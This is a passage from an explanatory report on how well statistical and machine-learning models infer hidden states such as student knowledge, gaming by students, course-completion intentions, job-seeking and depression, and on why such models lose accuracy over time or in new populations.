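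Missed cases matter more if flagged patients get care that others don't. In Simon's study, about half of the people who died were outside the top 5%. Spittal and colleagues therefore argue against using these models to screen patients or to decide who gets treatment. They also found the models no more accurate than older risk questionnaires. They recommend that everyone treated in hospital for self-harm have their needs assessed and receive effective aftercare. Some talking therapies work for these patients without anyone first sorting them by risk. The patients at highest risk may also not be the ones whom extra care would help most, as with customers who have already decided to leave.

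Both sides can accept the same accuracy figures and still disagree, because the value of a flag depends on what would happen without it. In the year before the alert trial, clinicians in the neurology clinics recorded a suicide-risk assessment in only 8% of visits by similar patients. A flag there can prompt a conversation that probably wouldn't have happened, and unflagged patients lose nothing. In a hospital that already assesses everyone after self-harm, a clinician who relies on the flags may spend less time with unflagged patients, even though their risk is only a little below average.

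## How accurately can learning software infer what students know and intend?

Learning software can check a prediction every time a student answers a question, whereas a clinic may never learn whether a patient it flagged was really at risk. Researchers have shared millions of these answers, so they can test many models on the same data. The models estimate knowledge, not intentions, but both are latent states. The results are therefore relevant to inferring intentions, since they show how well latent-state models perform when data is plentiful and every prediction can be checked quickly.

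### Estimating knowledge from answers

Bayesian knowledge tracing, which dates from 1994, is a hidden Markov model with two states for each skill: either the student has mastered it or she hasn't. Pradhan, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *StanBKT*, describe the standard model. Leaving aside versions that allow for forgetting, it needs four numbers:

- prior knowledge, the chance that a student has mastered the skill before the first question;
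- learning, the chance that a student who hasn't mastered it does so between one question and the next;
- guess, the chance that a student who hasn't mastered it answers correctly anyway;
- slip, the chance that a student who has mastered it answers wrongly.

Saputra (2026), in *When Knowledge-Tracing Rankings Depend on Available History*, tuned these numbers on data from ASSISTments, an American maths platform, and got 0.40 for prior knowledge, 0.15 for learning, 0.30 for guess and 0.20 for slip. Suppose that a student answers her first question correctly. Either she has mastered the skill and didn't slip, which has probability 0.40 × 0.80 = 0.32, or she hasn't and guessed, which has probability 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.18. The chance that she has mastered it is therefore:

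0.32 / (0.32 + 0.18) = 0.64

She may also learn the skill before her next question, which raises the estimate a little:

0.64 + 0.36 × 0.15 ≈ 0.69

A wrong answer would have lowered the estimated probability that the student knows the skill to 0.29 instead. Two more right answers would raise it from 0.69 to 0.96, just above the 0.95 at which tutoring programs have traditionally let students move on to the next skill.

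Pradhan and colleagues warn that different values of the four numbers can fit the same answers equally well, even though each number has a natural interpretation. For example, suppose 40% of students in one class know the skill at the start and guesses succeed 30% of the time, while in another class nobody knows it and guesses succeed 50% of the time. If the other numbers are the same, both classes will get 50% of first questions right, about 55% of second questions and 58% of third questions. Class averages therefore can't show which class started with some knowledge, but individual records can help, because where some students already know the skill, those who get the first question right will tend to do better on the second.

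A few studies have checked knowledge estimates against something other than the student's next answer. In *Looking for Sources of Error in Predicting Student's Knowledge*, Feng, Heffernan and Koedinger report a correlation of about 0.7 between their software's predictions and students' scores on a state test. This is good evidence that the software measured something lasting, but weaker evidence for any particular model of knowledge, because a student's percentage of right answers might also correlate well with the test.

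### Do neural networks do better?

In 2015 Piech and colleagues introduced deep knowledge tracing, which uses a neural network to process a student's whole sequence of answers across all skills. Neural models were more accurate than the original Bayesian one, but Pradhan and colleagues cite later studies in which the gap narrowed on several datasets once the Bayesian model allowed for forgetting.

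The maintainers of a popular ASSISTments dataset from 2009–2010 found duplicated records and released a corrected version. Duplicates can inflate the measured accuracy of a model that uses the full sequence of answers, because the model can predict a repeated answer by copying the one before it.

Saputra compared several models on a widely used copy of this dataset, testing them on 41,228 answers from 623 students who were left out of the training data. The table gives each model's AUC and Brier score. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better.

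| Model | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Same probability for every answer | 0.500 | 0.220 |
| Average for the skill | 0.623 | 0.210 |
| Bayesian knowledge tracing, tuned | 0.672 | 0.202 |
| Logistic model, past results on this skill | 0.698 | 0.198 |
| Logistic model, past results on all skills | 0.714 | 0.193 |
| Neural network | 0.747 | 0.180 |

The neural network was clearly the best, but its Brier score was only 18% lower than that of a forecast that ignored both the student and the question. Answers are hard to predict partly because students guess and slip, so a model can infer knowledge well and still get only a modest score for predicting answers. For example, if half of a class has mastered a skill and the guess and slip rates are the ones above, a model that correctly identified every student who had mastered it, and used no other information, would have an AUC of only 0.75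 for the next answer.

Without tuning, the Bayesian model ranked answers just as well (AUC 0.675), but its probabilities were off by about 12 percentage points on average, compared with 3 for the tuned version.

The comparison in the table wasn't quite fair, because the neural network was given the student's answers on every skill, in order, while the Bayesian model and the simpler logistic model were given only past results on the skill in question. When Saputra gave the logistic model counts of right and wrong answers across all skills, its gap with the neural network shrank by about a third.

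Saputra then ran a more even test on a separate sample of students from 2015, giving every model the same 20 most recent answers. The neural network's AUC was 0.699, slightly above the 0.691 of a logistic model that only counted right and wrong answers. But a logistic model that also used the order of the answers, such as whether the latest one was right, reached 0.705. When the models had only one previous answer, the logistic models scored 0.684 and the neural network 0.671.

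These gaps are small, and Saputra used only one training run of the neural network for this test, so the results don't show that logistic models are better in general. We also can't tell how much of the neural network's lead in the 2009 data came from extra information, because the students and the set-up were different. But a developer who sees a neural network beat a simple model should check whether both had the same data before choosing the more complex one.

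In *A Case Study Reexamining the Cold-Start Problem in Knowledge Tracing Models* (2026), Zhang, Baker and colleagues tested four models on newer ASSISTments data, with 390,509 answers from 4,743 students. They calculated the AUC separately for students' first attempt at a skill, their second attempt and so on.

| Model | 1st attempt | 2nd attempt | 3rd attempt | 8th attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
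| Bayesian knowledge tracing | 0.482 | 0.659 | 0.688 | 0.741 |
| Logistic model | 0.498 | 0.657 | 0.688 | 0.737 |
| Deep knowledge tracing | 0.635 | 0.698 | 0.717 | 0.760 |
| Neural network with a memory | 0.633 | 0.702 | 0.717 | 0.759 |

The simple models treat all students alike on their first attempt at a skill, so they do no better than guessing. A neural network can also use a student's work on other skills, since someone good at ratios will probably do well at percentages. Its lead over the Bayesian model shrinks from about 0.15 on the first attempt to 0.02 on the eighth, by which time the student's record on the skill itself contains most of the useful information.

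That early lead could still matter in practice. In the 2009 data, students moved on after three right answers in a row, so many made only a few attempts at each skill. Early attempts don't explain the whole lead, because in Saputra's 2009 comparison the neural network was also ahead on skills students had already practised, by 0.755 to 0.707.

Results also varied with the type of question. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, deep knowledge tracing had an AUC of 0.81 on fill-in-the-blank questions and 0.70 on multiple-choice questions. They suggest that multiple-choice questions may allow more guessing, which would make a right answer weaker evidence of knowledge.

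On many tests, newer neural models score at most a few hundredths higher than deep knowledge tracing. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Evaluation Framework for Benchmark and Model Diagnosis in Knowledge Tracing*, compared 15 neural models on three datasets. On maths questions from a 2020 competition, deep knowledge tracing scored 0.766 and the best newer model scored 0.801. On ASSISTments data from 2015, deep knowledge tracing scored 0.727, and nearly all the newer models scored the same or lower. One model, ATKT, scored 0.807, but its revised version, ATKTFix, scored 0.721.

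### What does a mastery score mean?

Teachers and tutoring programs usually need to decide whether a student is ready to move on, rather than predict the student's next answer. A model that predicts answers well may still be a poor guide to that decision.

Meng, Zhang and Lin (2026), in *One Mastery Threshold Does Not Fit All Knowledge Tracing Models*, applied the same cut-offs to six models on four datasets. With a cut-off of 0.80 on the ASSISTments data, Bayesian knowledge tracing would let students move on in 88.9% of cases, and deep knowledge tracing in 11.3%. (Each case is one student's work on one skill.)

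One reason is that the scores measure different things. The Bayesian score is the probability that the student has mastered the skill, whereas the neural score is based on the probability that her next answer will be right. The student above had a 0.96 chance of mastery after three right answers. Because she might slip, the chance that her next answer is right is only 0.96 × 0.80 + 0.04 × 0.30, or about 0.78. With a cut-off of 0.80, she would move on if the program applied it to mastery, but not if it applied it to her next answer. Even a student who had certainly mastered the skill could not score above 0.80 on the second measure, because the slip rate is 20%.

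The two scores have no simple conversion, however. The pattern reversed on data from a university database course. Deep knowledge tracing would have let every student move on from every skill at a cut-off of 0.80, while Bayesian tracing would have done so in about two thirds of cases.

A high probability of mastery may also be weak evidence that a student has learned the skill. On Junyi Academy, a Taiwanese maths platform, the Bayesian model gave a mastery score above 0.80 in 98.6% of cases, although its AUC for predicting answers was 0.508, barely better than guessing. On ASSISTments, students who passed the cut-off took 1.4 attempts on average, so many would have moved on after a single question. The Bayesian model also predicted answers much worse here than in Saputra's tests, so a better-fitted version might have been more selective.

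Raising the cut-off isn't a reliable remedy. When Meng and colleagues raised it from 0.50 to 0.80 for deep knowledge tracing on ASSISTments, the share of correct answers after students moved on rose by 13 percentage points. But this may simply be because only the strongest students still passed. At some settings, the students with the best earlier results were 3.26 times as likely to pass as those with the worst. Such a cut-off could keep weaker students practising old material for much longer without evidence that the extra practice helps them.

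Meng and colleagues cite one study in which students with higher Bayesian mastery scores performed better in the next lesson. This is a more useful check for a program that decides when students should move on, because it tests whether they were ready to.

### Students who try to avoid learning

Some students try to get through their exercises without thinking. They click through the hints until the software gives the answer, or enter 1, 2, 3 and 4 in turn until one works. Researchers call this "gaming the system". Because these students have an aim, detecting gaming is closer to inferring intention than estimating knowledge is. But researchers have usually checked their gaming detectors against an observer's judgement, not against what the student was trying to do.

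*Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom*, a 2004 study by Baker, Corbett and colleagues, shows why a school might want to detect gaming. They observed 70 students, aged about 12 to 14, using a tutoring program in maths lessons. Gaming took up only 3% of the time, but it was the only kind of off-task behaviour with a statistically significant link to lower scores on a test after the lesson. The correlation was −0.38, compared with −0.19 for chatting. The eight students who gamed most averaged 44% on the test, while 24 students who started with similarly low scores but were never seen gaming averaged 68%. With so few students, this difference could be due to chance.

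In *Detecting When Students Game The System, Across Tutor Subjects and Classroom Cohorts*, Baker, Corbett and colleagues built a detector from the program's logs and checked it against classroom observations. Some students gamed the system and learned little. The detector had an AUC of 0.85 for distinguishing them from students whom nobody had seen gaming, though it was close to guessing on a different lesson. Its AUC was 0.96 for distinguishing them from students who gamed but learned anyway. The detector's target therefore depended on how much students learned as well as on what they were trying to do.

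The observations were a rough ground truth. In the 2004 study, observers watched each student about eight times, for 20 seconds at a time. The two observers' estimates of how individual students spent their time correlated at 0.79 in a practice lesson, but the observers never watched the same student at the same moment, so nobody could check whether they would have agreed about a particular act.

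Detecting individual episodes of gaming is harder. *A Constraints-Based Approach to Fully Interpretable Neural Networks for Detecting Learner Behaviors* (Pinto and Paquette, 2025) compared a neural network with 13 rules that earlier researchers drew up by asking an expert to reason aloud. The study used short, expert-labelled records of students' actions, 6.8% of which showed gaming.

| Method | Share of gaming episodes caught | Share of flags that were correct |
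|---|---|---|
| Rules based on an expert's reasoning | 53% | 31% |
| Neural network | 42% | 32% |

With both methods, more than two thirds of the flags were false alarms. The network classified 91% of the records correctly, but a model that never flagged anyone would have been correct on 94%. The two methods performed about equally well even though the network hadn't learned any of the expert's 13 patterns, so a model doesn't need to use an expert's reasons to match the expert's labels.

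The labels may also be wrong about what students intended. A student who opens every hint may want to skip the problem, or to study the full solution before trying the next one. *Understanding Gaming the System by Analyzing Self-Regulated Learning in Think-Aloud Protocols* (2026) raises the possibility that gaming is sometimes a way for students to manage their own learning, even if it isn't a very good one. The software's design also seems to influence gaming more than students' characteristics do. If half a class starts gaming in the same exercise, the best explanation may be the exercise's poor design.

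Gaming also makes it harder to infer what students know. In *Measuring the Impact of Student Gaming Behaviors on Learner Modeling*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) added simulated gaming to students' records and found that knowledge-tracing models tended to become less accurate, especially when the simulated students guessed at random. Standard Bayesian tracing allows for guessing, but it uses the same guess rate for every student on a skill, so students who guess constantly get too much credit for their correct answers.

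### Plans to finish an online course

Free online courses provide a more direct test of intentions, because some universities have asked students at the start whether they plan to finish. *MOOC Completion and Retention in the Context of Student Intent* (Reich, 2014) compared students' answers with what they later did in nine Harvard courses. Just over half of the 79,525 people who answered said they planned to earn a certificate. On average across the courses, 22% of those who planned to earn one did so, compared with 6% of those who only planned to browse. *Student Success Prediction in MOOCs* (2017) gives a figure of around 30% for students who planned to earn a certificate.

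Stated plans were still informative. Reich estimated that students who planned to earn a certificate were 4.5 times as likely to do so as those who planned to browse, after allowing for their backgrounds and the course they took. No demographic characteristic predicted completion as well. But most students who planned to earn a certificate didn't, and the averages imply that roughly a quarter of the certificates went to people who hadn't said they planned to earn one. A model that predicted who earned a certificate using only whether each person had planned to would have an AUC of about 0.6.

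Plans predict completion much better when students state them later in a course or pay for a certificate. *Retention and Intention in Massive Open Online Courses*, by Daphne Koller and colleagues in EDUCAUSE Review, describes a course in which students could pay for a verified certificate. Of those who paid, 74% finished, compared with 9% of the others. Among students who said a month into the course that they strongly intended to finish, 96% of those who had paid and 84% of the rest finished. Many of the students who would drop out had already left by then, so these figures don't show that asking in the first week would work as well.

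Koller and colleagues also tried to explain how long students kept watching videos by assuming two hidden groups, one that left at a constant high rate and one that left at a constant low rate. They suggested that asking students about their plans might show who belonged to which group. In Reich's data, however, no group of students with the same stated plan left at a constant rate. In every group, many people left in the first few days, fewer left in the middle of the course, and the rate rose again in the second half, though those who planned to finish were less likely to leave at any given time. The two hidden groups therefore didn't correspond neatly to what students said they intended, although they may have been a convenient way to describe viewing.

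#### Predicting who will drop out

Students' clicks predict dropout far better than their plans at the start of a course predict completion. Whitehill (2017), in *Delving Deeper into MOOC Student Dropout Prediction*, used clicks to predict who would drop out of 40 Harvard courses, with an average AUC of 0.90 over eight weeks. Those models were trained and tested on the same course, which can't be done while a course is running because nobody yet knows who will finish. When Whitehill instead trained the models on whether students had kept going so far, the AUC was 0.87. Gardner and Brooks (2018), in *Dropout Model Evaluation in MOOCs*, found that clicks predicted dropout significantly better than forum posts or assignments.

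This accuracy is less surprising given that a student who hasn't opened the course for three weeks has probably already left, just as an online shopper with a book in the basket has already started to buy it. A warning to the teacher may come too late to help the student.

Some "early" warnings also depend on later information. For example, a researcher might test a week-three forecast using the total number of days each student was active during the course. That total includes days after week three, so it partly reveals who stayed. *When Can We Trust Early Warnings?* (2026) calls this temporal leakage and proposes a test that allows only data from before the forecast date. *A Unified Survival Benchmark for Temporal Dropout Risk Prediction in Learning Analytics* (2026) similarly argues for treating dropout risk as something that changes during the course, because a student who was safe in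 week two may be about to leave in week six.

Even an accurate forecast of dropout wouldn't reveal what a student intends. A student who got what she wanted and one who found the course too hard could leave identical records, as could patients who stop using a mental health app for different reasons. A university could tell such students apart more easily by asking about their plans at the start, although plans can change once students have seen the course.

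### Does acting on the inference help students learn?

In the classroom study of gaming, students scored an average of 40% before using the tutoring program and 71% afterwards. The study had no comparison group, so some of the improvement could have come from taking a similar test twice. Even a randomised trial of the program against ordinary lessons wouldn't show that its estimates of what students knew had helped, because the program also gave them practice, hints and immediate feedback.

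A trial that changes only the rule for moving on is more informative. Meng and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Matayoshi and colleagues that randomly assigned students on ALEKS, a learning platform, to stricter or looser mastery rules. Students remembered modestly more under the stricter rule, though the effect varied between students and subjects. So the choice of cut-off can affect learning, but the benefit may have come from extra practice rather than better judgement of who needed it.

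The Global Learning Council's *Gaming the System* describes work by Baker in which a tutoring program responded to detected gaming by returning to the material the student had skipped, and gaming fell by half. This reduction is useful only if students learn more as a result. Baker and colleagues warn that students may learn to trick the detector if the program's response gives them a reason to.

The largest experiment, *Scaling up behavioral science interventions in online education*, by Kizilcec, Reich, Yeomans and colleagues, tested short exercises on about 250,000 students in 247 online courses over two and a half years. Exercises that helped students manage their own study made them more active in the first few weeks but didn't raise completion rates. Exercises that connected the course to what students valued raised completion among students in developing countries, but only in courses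 where those students had been finishing less often than others.

The researchers also tried to use machine learning to predict which courses would have this gap and which exercise would suit each student, but found minimal evidence that it could do either. The models were choosing between types of help, not inferring intentions, but a service that infers a student's plans faces the same problem, because it can correctly infer that she wants to finish without being able to predict what would help her do so.

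## Do inferences hold over time and for new groups of people?

A service that correctly infers on Monday that a student wants to finish her course may be wrong by Friday because she has changed her mind. Newer data about her could reveal the change, but it wouldn't help if another analyst would find different states in the same records, or if the model learned from students who used an older version of the software. A model can also fail as soon as someone applies it to people at another school or hospital.

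### How quickly an inference goes out of date

In Ebbes and Netzer's hidden Markov model for a social network, a member who is actively looking for a job has a 50% chance of still actively looking a month later. If that chance is the same every month, an unbroken search lasts 1 / (1 − 0.5) = 2 months on average, and one in eight (0.5³) continues for three more months.

People can also stop looking and start again. The last column of the table accounts for this by using all the transition probabilities in the model.

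| Months since the person was actively looking | Has looked without a break | Is looking that month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 28% |
| 3 | 13% | 18% |
| 6 | 2% | 10% |

In the long run, the model puts about 9% of members in the active state at any time. It also implies that if a recruiter used a perfect January list of active seekers in April, about 82 of every 100 people on it would no longer be looking. By July the list would be hardly better than a random sample of members.

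Real lists of job-seekers are far from perfect. On average, the model gave people who were looking for a job only a 21% chance of doing so. Without new data, that figure should fall to about 10% after three months. An undated "job-seeker" label on a network profile would not reflect this decline.

Ebbes and Netzer note that two months is fairly close to the median spell of unemployment, about ten weeks. This is a loose check, because many job seekers are still employed. The 50% is also an average, and some people are more likely than others to keep searching. If half of the active seekers had an 80% chance of continuing each month and the other half had a 20% chance, the average would still be 50%, but 26% of them would search for three more months without a break, twice as many as in the table.

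### Different analysts can find different states

The two-month estimate comes from a version of the model with one state for active seekers. Ebbes and Netzer also fitted a version with two such states, one for those who use the site heavily and one for those who use it moderately. Both versions had six states in total and predicted survey answers about equally well, but they lead to very different conclusions about job-seekers.

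| | One active state | Two active states |
|---|---|---|
| Share of users actively looking in the first month | 8% | 24% |
| Expected length of an active search | 2.0 months | 1.8 months starting from moderate use, 4.6 from heavy use |

In the survey four months later, 11% of members said they were actively looking. The version with two active states allowed for errors in survey answers. This tied its states less closely to what people said, so its "active" label may cover many people who weren't looking. Ebbes and Netzer stopped at six states, partly because the estimates became less stable when they tried more.

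Analysts usually also assume that everyone has the same number of states. In *Heterogeneity in HMM*, Padilla, Montoya and Netzer (2019) examined what happens when this is false. They simulated 500 customers, some of whom moved between low, medium and high states in which they bought 10%, 50% and 90% of the time. The rest never entered the high state. They then fitted standard hidden Markov models and used several common criteria to choose the number of states.

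The criteria favoured three states for everyone even when only 25 of the 500 customers (5%) had three. A three-state model can describe everybody's purchases, including those of the 25 people whom a two-state model can't describe well. But the third state has no meaning for the other 475. The model may include a high state that they never visit, so its numbers for that state could be anything, or it may split their medium state into two near-copies.

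If a model splits the medium state into two copies, one solution might have the customer staying in the same copy 70% of the time and switching to the other 15% of the time, while another has her staying 25% of the time and switching 60% of the time. Both fit her purchases equally well, because she buys half the time in either copy, but she looks settled in the first solution and restless in the second. Software often fits these models by starting from a guess and improving it step by step, so the starting values can determine which solution the analyst reports. Trying many starting values can expose this problem, but neither that nor a longer record of her purchases can show which solution is right.

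The mistake also distorts results for the customers who really have three states. In the simulation, these customers had an 85% chance of staying in the high state from one period to the next, so they stayed for 6.7 periods on average. The table shows the three-state model's estimates for them.

| Share of customers with only two states | Estimated chance of staying in the high state | Implied average stay |
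|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73% | 3.6 periods |
| 80% | 68% | 3.1 periods |
| 90% | 67% | 3.0 periods |
| 95% | 49% | 1.9 periods |

A firm relying on these estimates might spend money to keep its best customers active when they were already staying roughly two to three and a half times as long as it thought. When Padilla and colleagues instead let the number of states vary between customers, the estimate rose to the true figure of 85%. That model assigned 82% of customers the right number of states.

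They then applied both models to 300 players of an online game. The standard model found a middle state in which people played on 58% of days and had about an even chance of leaving the state each day. In the more flexible model, three quarters of the players had three states, and in their middle state they played on only 25% of days and usually stayed in that state. The flexible model was better at identifying who would stop playing, with an AUC of 0.87 compared with 0.83. But nobody knows how many states real players have, so better predictions don't prove that the model found the right states.

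### Models also age

Even if an analyst chooses the states well, a model can lose accuracy as people and software change. Levin, Baker and colleagues (2022) call this "detector rot" in *Evaluating Gaming Detector Model Robustness Over Time*. They studied models that detect when students game the system, using data from the same maths tutoring program in 2005 and 2021. Human coders had labelled short records of students' actions as gaming or not.

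| AUC | Built and tested on 2005 data | Built and tested on 2021 data | Built on 2005 data, tested on 2021 data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single decision tree | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Random forest | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.51 |
| Neural network | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.33 |

The single tree performed almost as well after 16 years, while the random forest dropped to the level of guessing. XGBoost did worse than guessing. Given one record with gaming and one without, it ranked the wrong one higher two times out of three. A school that tested random forests and single trees in 2005 would have chosen the random forest, which later failed.

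Changes to the software may have caused much of this. In the 2005 data, XGBoost relied heavily on whether the program recognised a wrong answer as a common mistake. The developers later added more mistakes to the program's list, so the same wrong answer could be coded differently in 2021. The program had also begun to make students wait a few seconds between hints, so clicking through all of them took longer. Levin and colleagues couldn't tell which changes mattered, or how much students themselves had changed.

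Only 31 of the 594 records from 2021 showed gaming, so the results are imprecise. The old tree's true AUC on new data could plausibly be between about 0.61 and 0.82, but XGBoost's failure is too large to be due to chance.

#### Five school years of maths answers

In *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models*, Lee, Frenk and colleagues (2025) measured how the performance of knowledge-tracing models changes over time. They trained the models on one school year's answers and tested them on answers from the same year and later ones, from 2019–20 to 2023–24. The answers came from the ASSISTments platform, according to a shorter account of the work, Lee and Heffernan's *Concept Drift Detection for Knowledge Tracing* (2025). Each training sample contained 50,000 completed assignments, so differences in the amount of data don't explain the results.

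The table gives estimates from trend lines fitted to all the tests. The last two models use attention, a method that lets a neural network give some past answers more weight than others.

| Model | Adjustable numbers | AUC in the training year | AUC lost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian knowledge tracing | 2,012 | 0.84 | 0.010 |
| Logistic model | 1,208 | 0.73 | 0.015 |
| Deep knowledge tracing | 734,026 | 0.74 | 0.020 |
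| Attention model, by skill | 262,982 | 0.88 | 0.028 |
| Attention model, by exercise | 12,400,658 | 0.92 | 0.049 |

The attention model that tracked individual exercises performed best at first, but its trend line falls below the Bayesian model's after about two years. After four years, its AUC was about 0.77, compared with 0.82 for the Bayesian model. Lee and colleagues therefore suggest using complex models where data is plentiful and someone can refit them every two or three years, and simpler models where they have to last without refitting.

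Size alone doesn't explain which models lost accuracy fastest, since deep knowledge tracing has more adjustable numbers than the attention model that works by skill, yet lost less accuracy. Lee and colleagues suspect, but haven't tested, that attention models pick up patterns between answers that are far apart, such as the order in which teachers cover topics, and that these patterns change when the curriculum does.

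The results may also exaggerate how much models normally age. The only comparison across four years starts in 2019–20, when the pandemic first closed schools. The number of students in the data fell from 437,500 in 2020–21 to 50,896 in 2023–24, so the later students may have been a different kind of user. The Bayesian model also beat deep knowledge tracing by a wide margin here, which it hadn't done in other studies, so another version of either model might have aged differently.

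#### When people respond to the detector

Some models work less well over time because people learn how to beat them. *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments* (2025) describes a detector for test-takers who fill in memorised templates instead of writing their own answers. After its release, the share of answers it flagged fell steadily. The developers looked at recent answers and at social media, where influencers were telling test-takers that the algorithm had changed, and concluded that people had switched to new templates rather than stopped using them. Each update to the detector raised the detection rate again. This problem is rare when people gain nothing by misleading the model, as when a shop predicts who will buy an umbrella.

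### Detecting depression in another year

GLOBEM is the largest public test of whether phones and wearables can detect depression over several years. *GLOBEM Dataset* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) followed 497 students at one American university for ten weeks each spring from 2018 to 2021. Some took part more than once, which gave 705 person-years of data on location, phone use, calls, nearby Bluetooth devices, steps and sleep. The models had to infer whether a student would report at least mild symptoms on a questionnaire, so they were tested against self-reports of a state related to intention.

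Xu and colleagues tested 18 algorithms, nine designed to detect depression and nine designed to work well on new kinds of data. The table shows balanced accuracy (guessing scores 50%) for the algorithm that did best within a year, the best earlier depression detector across years, and the best algorithm for new data.

| Algorithm | Same students, later weeks of the same term | A year left out of training | Same students, another year |
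|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues' earlier detector | 69.1% | 50.2% | 49.4% |
| Chikersal and colleagues' detector | 64.9% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| Reorder | 62.6% | 54.7% | 57.3% |

The detector that performed best within a single year did no better than guessing in a new year. Even Reorder's score of 54.7% would be of little practical use. Students reported at least mild symptoms on 47% of weekly surveys, so if an algorithm with this score recognised students with and without symptoms equally well, about 52% of those it flagged would have symptoms.

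Accuracy was also poor when models were tested on the same students in a different year. The students' lives had changed, most obviously in 2020, when daily step counts fell by nearly half. A student who hardly left her room might have been depressed in spring 2019, but in spring 2020 she might just have been following pandemic restrictions. Models trained on the two years before the pandemic and tested on the two years after it began, or the reverse, reached at most 52.8% accuracy.

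Some links did hold in all four years. Students who had slept less over the previous two weeks, or unlocked their phones more at night, tended to report more symptoms of depression. These correlations were only slightly above 0.1 in size, so each accounted for little more than 1% of the variation in symptoms.

### Predicting recovery in another drug trial

In *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*, Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test on five trials of antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia. They tried to predict which of 1,513 patients would meet the criteria for remission after four weeks. Remission isn't an intention, and their models used 217 pieces of information, such as symptoms, psychiatric history and blood tests, instead of behavioural traces. But the trials are a good test of transfer because they all measured symptoms on the same scale,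 at the same point in treatment, in people with the same diagnosis.

| How the researchers tested the models | Average balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| On the patients used to build the model | 72% |
| On other patients from the same trial | 60% |
| On patients from another trial | 54% |
| On one trial, after training on the other four | 54% |

The models seemed to beat guessing by 22 percentage points on the original patients. That advantage fell to 10 points on new patients from the same trial, because the models had fitted chance patterns in the original patients. It fell to four points in other trials. Only three of the 20 tests between pairs of trials gave results reliably better than guessing.

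Pooling four trials gave the models more varied data and more patients to learn from (1,032 to 1,414, compared with 99 to 481 in a single trial), but it didn't improve their average performance. Random forests, which can find more complicated patterns, also failed to transfer.

This shows that accurate predictions in one trial are weak evidence that predictions will be accurate in the next. These were carefully run trials by large companies, and ordinary clinics vary more. It may still be possible to predict how patients will respond. Chekroud and colleagues point out that the trials didn't record patients' social circumstances, which have helped predict outcomes elsewhere.

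### Other schools and other groups

In 2005, Baker and colleagues described two difficulties in applying a model to new classes or lessons. A new class may develop its own tricks for getting through the exercises, and a new lesson may have a different layout, so the same trick leaves a different record. Their detector of these tricks, known as gaming, performed close to chance on a lesson it hadn't been trained on.

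Even when a detector recognises a behaviour, that behaviour may not mean what it meant in earlier studies. Huang, Dang and colleagues (2022) applied a previously validated gaming detector in experiments with an algebra tutor. Earlier research had often linked gaming to poor learning, but the gaming detected in these experiments wasn't associated with learning, so a teacher couldn't have relied on the detector to identify students who were falling behind.

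A model may be less accurate in a new group because the state is harder to infer there, rather than because the model has failed to transfer. In *Generalizing Automated Detection of the Robustness of Student Learning*, Baker, Corbett and Gowda (2013) tested two detectors built for a genetics tutor on a new population of students. The detector that estimated how well prepared students were for future learning lost more accuracy than the other, apparently partly because this was generally harder to infer in the new population. Researchers can separate the two explanations by building a second model on local data. If the local model is no more accurate, using the old one has not reduced accuracy.

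There is less evidence on transfer between demographic groups. The schizophrenia trials included one of teenagers and one of older adults. The only three successful transfers were between trials of adults aged 18 and over, which might suggest that models transfer better between similar patients, but the pattern didn't hold when the researchers defined recovery in other ways. In education, Lee and colleagues cite work by Deho and colleagues that links changes in the data over time to bias in models of students. A model could become less accurate for a small group while its average accuracy stays the same, so a school would need to check each group separately.

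Some models do transfer. The single decision tree still detected gaming after 16 years, and Bayesian knowledge tracing lost little accuracy over four years. Both models are simple and inferred things closely tied to what students did in the software. In a new class, it is easier to recognise that a student is entering 1, 2, 3 and 4 in turn than that she is depressed.

### Why do good results disappear?

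Small samples explain part of the drop in accuracy. A model with 217 pieces of information about each of 99 patients will pick up many patterns that occur by chance. Chekroud told PsychiatryOnline in *Many AI-Guided Psychosis Prediction Tools Not Much Better Than Chance* (2024) that models built on small samples had generated more enthusiasm than they deserved. But testing on new patients from the same trial already removes most of the false gain from chance patterns, and accuracy fell again in other trials.

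Another possible cause is leakage, where a model has already seen information about the people it is tested on. In GLOBEM's test within a year, the algorithms learned from the first 80% of each student's data and predicted the last 20%. Xu and colleagues also found that a simple model, after learning from 50 days of data per participant, could match a day's record to the right one of 705 person-years 46% of the time. An algorithm that recognises a student can learn that she usually reports symptoms and predict that she will do so again, without learning anything about depression that applies to other people. This probably accounts for some of the drop from 69% to 50%, though Xu and colleagues didn't measure how much.

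The remaining explanation is that the two settings really do differ. Lee and Heffernan distinguish several ways this can happen. There may be more people of a certain kind, such as students who work mostly at night. The outcome may become more common. Or the same behaviour may come to mean something else, which they call concept drift. For example, staying at home means something different during a lockdown, and so does a wrong answer once the software starts to code it differently. Concept drift is the hardest to deal with, because the model has learned a relationship that no longer exists.

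### What helps?

Recalibration may be enough if the base rate is all that has changed. In the schizophrenia trials, 47% of patients in their first episode reached remission, compared with 24% of older adults. Suppose a model correctly identified 72% of those who would recover and 72% of those who wouldn't, in both groups. Its predictions of remission would be right about 70% of the time for first-episode patients and 45% of the time for older adults. A clinic could correct the stated probabilities using the local remission rate. But this wouldn't change the order of patients within a group, so it can't fix a model that ranks them no better than chance.

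Personal models don't compare one person's habits with another's, but they still depend on that person staying the same. GLOBEM's best result for students in another year was only 57.3%. In the year-long study of people with depression, personal models mostly did only slightly better than predicting each person's own average. A personal model also needs regular answers from the person, such as weekly mood reports, which already contain much of what the model is meant to infer.

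New labels from the setting where the model will be used made the largest difference. A random forest trained on the 18,737 labelled records in Levin and colleagues' 2005 data had an AUC of only 0.51 in 2021. The same method reached 0.93 when trained on fewer than 600 records from 2021. The second figure is uncertain because there were only 31 examples of gaming, but the gap is far too wide to be due to chance.

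How hard it is to get new labels depends on what the model infers. A tutoring program gets a new label every time a student answers a question, so its owners can easily refit a knowledge-tracing model. People must read and label records to refit a gaming detector, so schools and software firms seldom do it. A networking site that infers job-seeking could survey a small random sample of members every few months to check whether the model is still accurate and estimate how common job-seeking has become.

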